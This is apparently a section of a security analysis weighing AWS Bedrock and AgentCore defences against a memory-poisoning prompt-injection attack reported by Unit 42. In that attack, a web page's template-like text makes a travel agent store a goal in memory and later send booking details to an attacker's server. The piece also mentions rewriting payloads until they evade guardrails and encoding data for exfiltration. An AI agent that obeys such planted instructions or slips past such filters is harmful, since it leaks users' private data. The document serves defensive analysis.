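The extra step uses `ApplyGuardrail`, which checks any text against a guardrail without running a model. On Bedrock Agents, the developer can call it from the Lambda function that carries out a tool call. The function would fetch the web page, send its text to `ApplyGuardrail`, and return the page to the agent only if the guardrail did not intervene.

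This is a good place for a check because a blocked page never enters the live session or the transcript, so the summarizing model can't copy anything from it. The developer can protect the summarization call from this page without access to that call.

However, the developer must label the text as `INPUT` or `OUTPUT`, and this setting could undermine the check. According to AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* (2026), `INPUT` is for content from a user and `OUTPUT` is for applying the guardrail's output rules, typically to a model's response. A web page is neither user content nor a model's response. AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* labels tool results as `OUTPUT` in its sample code, and describes this check as most necessary for tools that fetch pages from sites outside the developer's control.

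AWS doesn't say in its `ApplyGuardrail` instructions whether the prompt-attack filter runs on text labeled as output, but most of the evidence suggests that it doesn't. AWS defines prompt attacks as user prompts, and its example configuration for the filter sets a strength only for input. However, its console instructions mention separate levels for prompts and responses, which makes this less clear. Redpanda, a software company whose AI gateway can apply Bedrock guardrails, says in its documentation that prompt-attack detection runs only on input. An example from the security company Trend Micro sets the filter to high for input and to none for output.

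If that is right, a developer who copied AWS's sample could check every web page for harmful content and personal data without checking it for prompt injection. Labeling the page as `INPUT` should avoid this and fits AWS's advice to treat external data as user input.

A newer call, `InvokeGuardrailChecks`, gives developers another way to do this. According to AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application*, they can run prompt-attack detection as a separate check after a tool returns a result. The call only returns a score between 0 and 1, so developers have to write the code that acts on it. But the sample agent in AWS's *Safeguard your agentic AI applications with the Amazon Bedrock Guardrails InvokeGuardrailChecks API* runs the prompt-attack check only on the user's message. It checks tool output for violence, hate and personal data, and those checks would not catch Unit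 42's page.

Even if the filter runs on the page, it may not detect the attack. AWS's example of prompt injection tells a banking assistant to ignore everything earlier and explain how to bake a pizza. Unit 42's text instead looked like part of a summarization template. An attacker with an AWS account could keep rewriting such a text until it passed a similarly configured guardrail.

In *Securing AI agents*, Matsuzaki tried a related attack on a Bedrock agent on behalf of Datadog, which sells a competing guardrail. The agent read a GitHub issue containing an instruction to fetch a dummy credential and include it in the reply. A guardrail in the tool's code detected the credential when the second tool returned it, but the agent still leaked it because Matsuzaki had turned blocking off to watch the whole attack. The test showed that a secret was detected, but Matsuzaki does not report whether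 the Bedrock guardrail recognized the instruction in the issue. A detection rate also cannot be calculated from a single demonstration.

Matsuzaki explains that the Lambda function receives the details of the current tool call but not the full conversation. When the page-reading tool gets an address containing booking details, its code therefore cannot check the conversation to see whether the user asked for that page.

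A guardrail on tool input could still check for personal data. AWS's sample lets the developer use different guardrails for different tools, so a page-reading tool could have a stricter filter than a booking tool, which needs the traveler's details. A strict filter on the page-reading tool, which usually doesn't need them, might have blocked a URL containing a name or email address. It would be less likely to detect a destination and a date, and the attacker could have the agent encode the data first.

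### Controls at other steps

Limiting the agent to a list of approved domains could block both its visit to the malicious guide and the later transfer. Unit 42 recommends such lists, or tools that deny access by default, especially where a tool connects outside content to memory.

A list of approved sites makes a travel assistant less useful if it stops the assistant from reading a guide that the user has found. An approved site might also carry text from strangers, such as hotel reviews, which would let the attacker plant instructions without owning a domain. The list would still make it harder to get the data out, because the attacker would need an approved site where they could read the incoming requests. Blocking only known malicious domains is weaker, since an attacker can register a new one.

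Unit 42 is part of Palo Alto Networks, which sells a URL filtering product called Advanced URL Filtering. Unit 42's report also recommends the company's Prisma AIRS for detecting prompt attacks and its AI Access Security for monitoring the use of AI tools. These recommendations may be sound, but Unit 42 does not report testing any of the products against its attack.

#### Changing the summarization prompt

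If a malicious page gets through, the developer can still make the summarization prompt harder to manipulate. AWS's guide repeats the advice to use unpredictable tags, here built from a unique token called a nonce. It also advises giving the tags that guardrails use a new suffix for each request.

A developer could rename the conversation tags in the summarization template, which would break a payload copied from the default. But the new names would stay the same across sessions, so an attacker who learned them could forge the tags. A proper nonce would require the service to put a fresh value into each prompt. Delimiters also only mark where the untrusted text is. In the experiments by Ye and colleagues, writing style outweighed a correct label, which suggests that a model might sometimes follow template-like text even between intact tags.

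The developer could also limit summaries to the two required topics and tell the model not to record instructions from tool output. This would remove the obvious place for a "validation goal". However, it works only if the model follows the rule, and the attacker could rewrite the instructions as a user goal, such as wanting the assistant to validate every booking. The default template has one placeholder for the whole conversation, so editing the words around it would still leave the web page in the prompt.

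#### Stopping the later transfer

User confirmation would take effect in the later session, just before the agent sends the data. When a developer turns it on for a tool, the service waits for the user to approve each call. AWS recommends it especially for actions that change an application's data, such as making a booking. A page-reading tool doesn't seem to do this, so a developer who followed the advice might require confirmation for bookings but not for the tool the agent uses to send the data.

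If the page-reading tool also required confirmation, the user could refuse the request to the attacker's server, but only if the application showed the full address and the user read it. A user who has to approve every page may soon stop checking closely. Confirmation would not have helped in the first session, because the user wanted the agent to read the guide.

AWS also suggests a method called plan-verify-execute, in which the model writes a complete plan for the user's request before it calls any tools. The developer's code then allows only the actions in the plan, so an instruction in a tool's output cannot add another action. AWS describes the method as robust for agents that have a limited range of tasks and don't need to change their plans while working.

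Checking an agent's actions against its plan doesn't stop memory poisoning, because the attacker's instructions are present before planning starts. A check against the plan in Unit 42's log would have approved the request to the attacker's server. AWS acknowledges the same weakness when the user's own prompt is malicious, and suggests using Guardrails to address it. But an attached guardrail checks what the user types, which in this case was an ordinary booking request.

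The method could work if the model planned without access to memory, but the agent would then benefit less from its memory. AWS also lets developers write their own rules for unexpected tool calls. For example, a rule might let the page-reading tool open only addresses that the user supplied in the current session. That rule would have allowed the travel guide and blocked the later transfer, but it would also have stopped the agent from following links by itself.

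#### Finding the attack afterwards

Bedrock's model invocation logs record each prompt and response, and its traces record the agent's reasoning, tool calls and use of memory. An investigator could use both to find the hidden text, the extra topic in the summary and the address that received the data. The developer would also know which memories to delete.

Logs don't stop an attack unless someone or something monitors them. AWS suggests alerts for unusual patterns, such as repetitively structured prompts or a jump in the number of queries. Unit 42's agent made one extra web request during a normal booking, which would be easy to miss among many users' requests. An alert for web requests that send booking details to an unfamiliar domain would suit this attack better. The logs also contain private conversations, so they need protection too.

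### AWS's 2026 guidance for AgentCore

In June 2026, AWS extended its guardrails to tool traffic on AgentCore by adding them to the policies that control its gateway, through which agents can reach their tools. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026), these guardrails can check both what an agent sends to a tool and what comes back. They run outside the agent's code, so a manipulated agent can't skip them. Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* lists prompt injection among the categories that a policy can look for.

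This covers the two places that an attached guardrail misses on Bedrock Agents, if the developer writes the policy and sends the tool's traffic through the gateway. It would still stop a payload like Unit 42's only if the filter recognized the text.

AWS's security guidance for AgentCore also discusses memory poisoning by name. *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls* treats it mainly as a danger that spreads between users or agents that share memory. AWS recommends separate memory partitions and access rules for each agent, and exercises that simulate poisoning. Separate memories limited the damage in Unit 42's demonstration but did not protect the user who opened the page.

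For sensitive memories, AWS also recommends cryptographic signatures, which reveal whether someone has altered a record since it was written. They would not detect Unit 42's attack, because the normal summarization process produced the poisoned summary. The system would have signed it like any other summary, and the signature would have been valid.

AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP02 Validate and sanitize memory inputs* deals more directly with this kind of attack. One common mistake it lists is checking content where it enters through the public interface but ignoring tool output and the process that turns past events into long-term memories. A Bedrock agent that relies on an attached guardrail and the pre-processing prompt has much the same weakness.

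AWS advises AgentCore customers to check tool output with `ApplyGuardrail` before storing it. It also advises running guardrails again before consolidation, when the system summarizes or merges stored events into long-term records, to catch anything the first check missed. Its other recommendations are to have a person review ambiguous content and to test whether new content fits the agent's current task. An instruction to send booking details to an unknown website should seem out of place in a session about national parks, even if it contains none of the usual signs of prompt injection.

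The practical steps are less complete than the advice. They cover where to put the check before storage, but not how to insert one before consolidation. The step on configuring guardrails lists forbidden topics, word filters and sensitive information filters, but omits the prompt-attack filter. A developer who followed it literally could build a memory check without the filter that AWS's representatives told Unit 42 was effective.

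AWS makes customers responsible for preventing prompt injection on AgentCore, including in memory extraction, as it does on Bedrock Agents. AgentCore's managed setup has no direct equivalent of Bedrock Agents' separate pre-processing prompt. Memory is on by default there, so a developer who moves an agent to it may get memory without asking for it, but still has to add checks on what gets stored.
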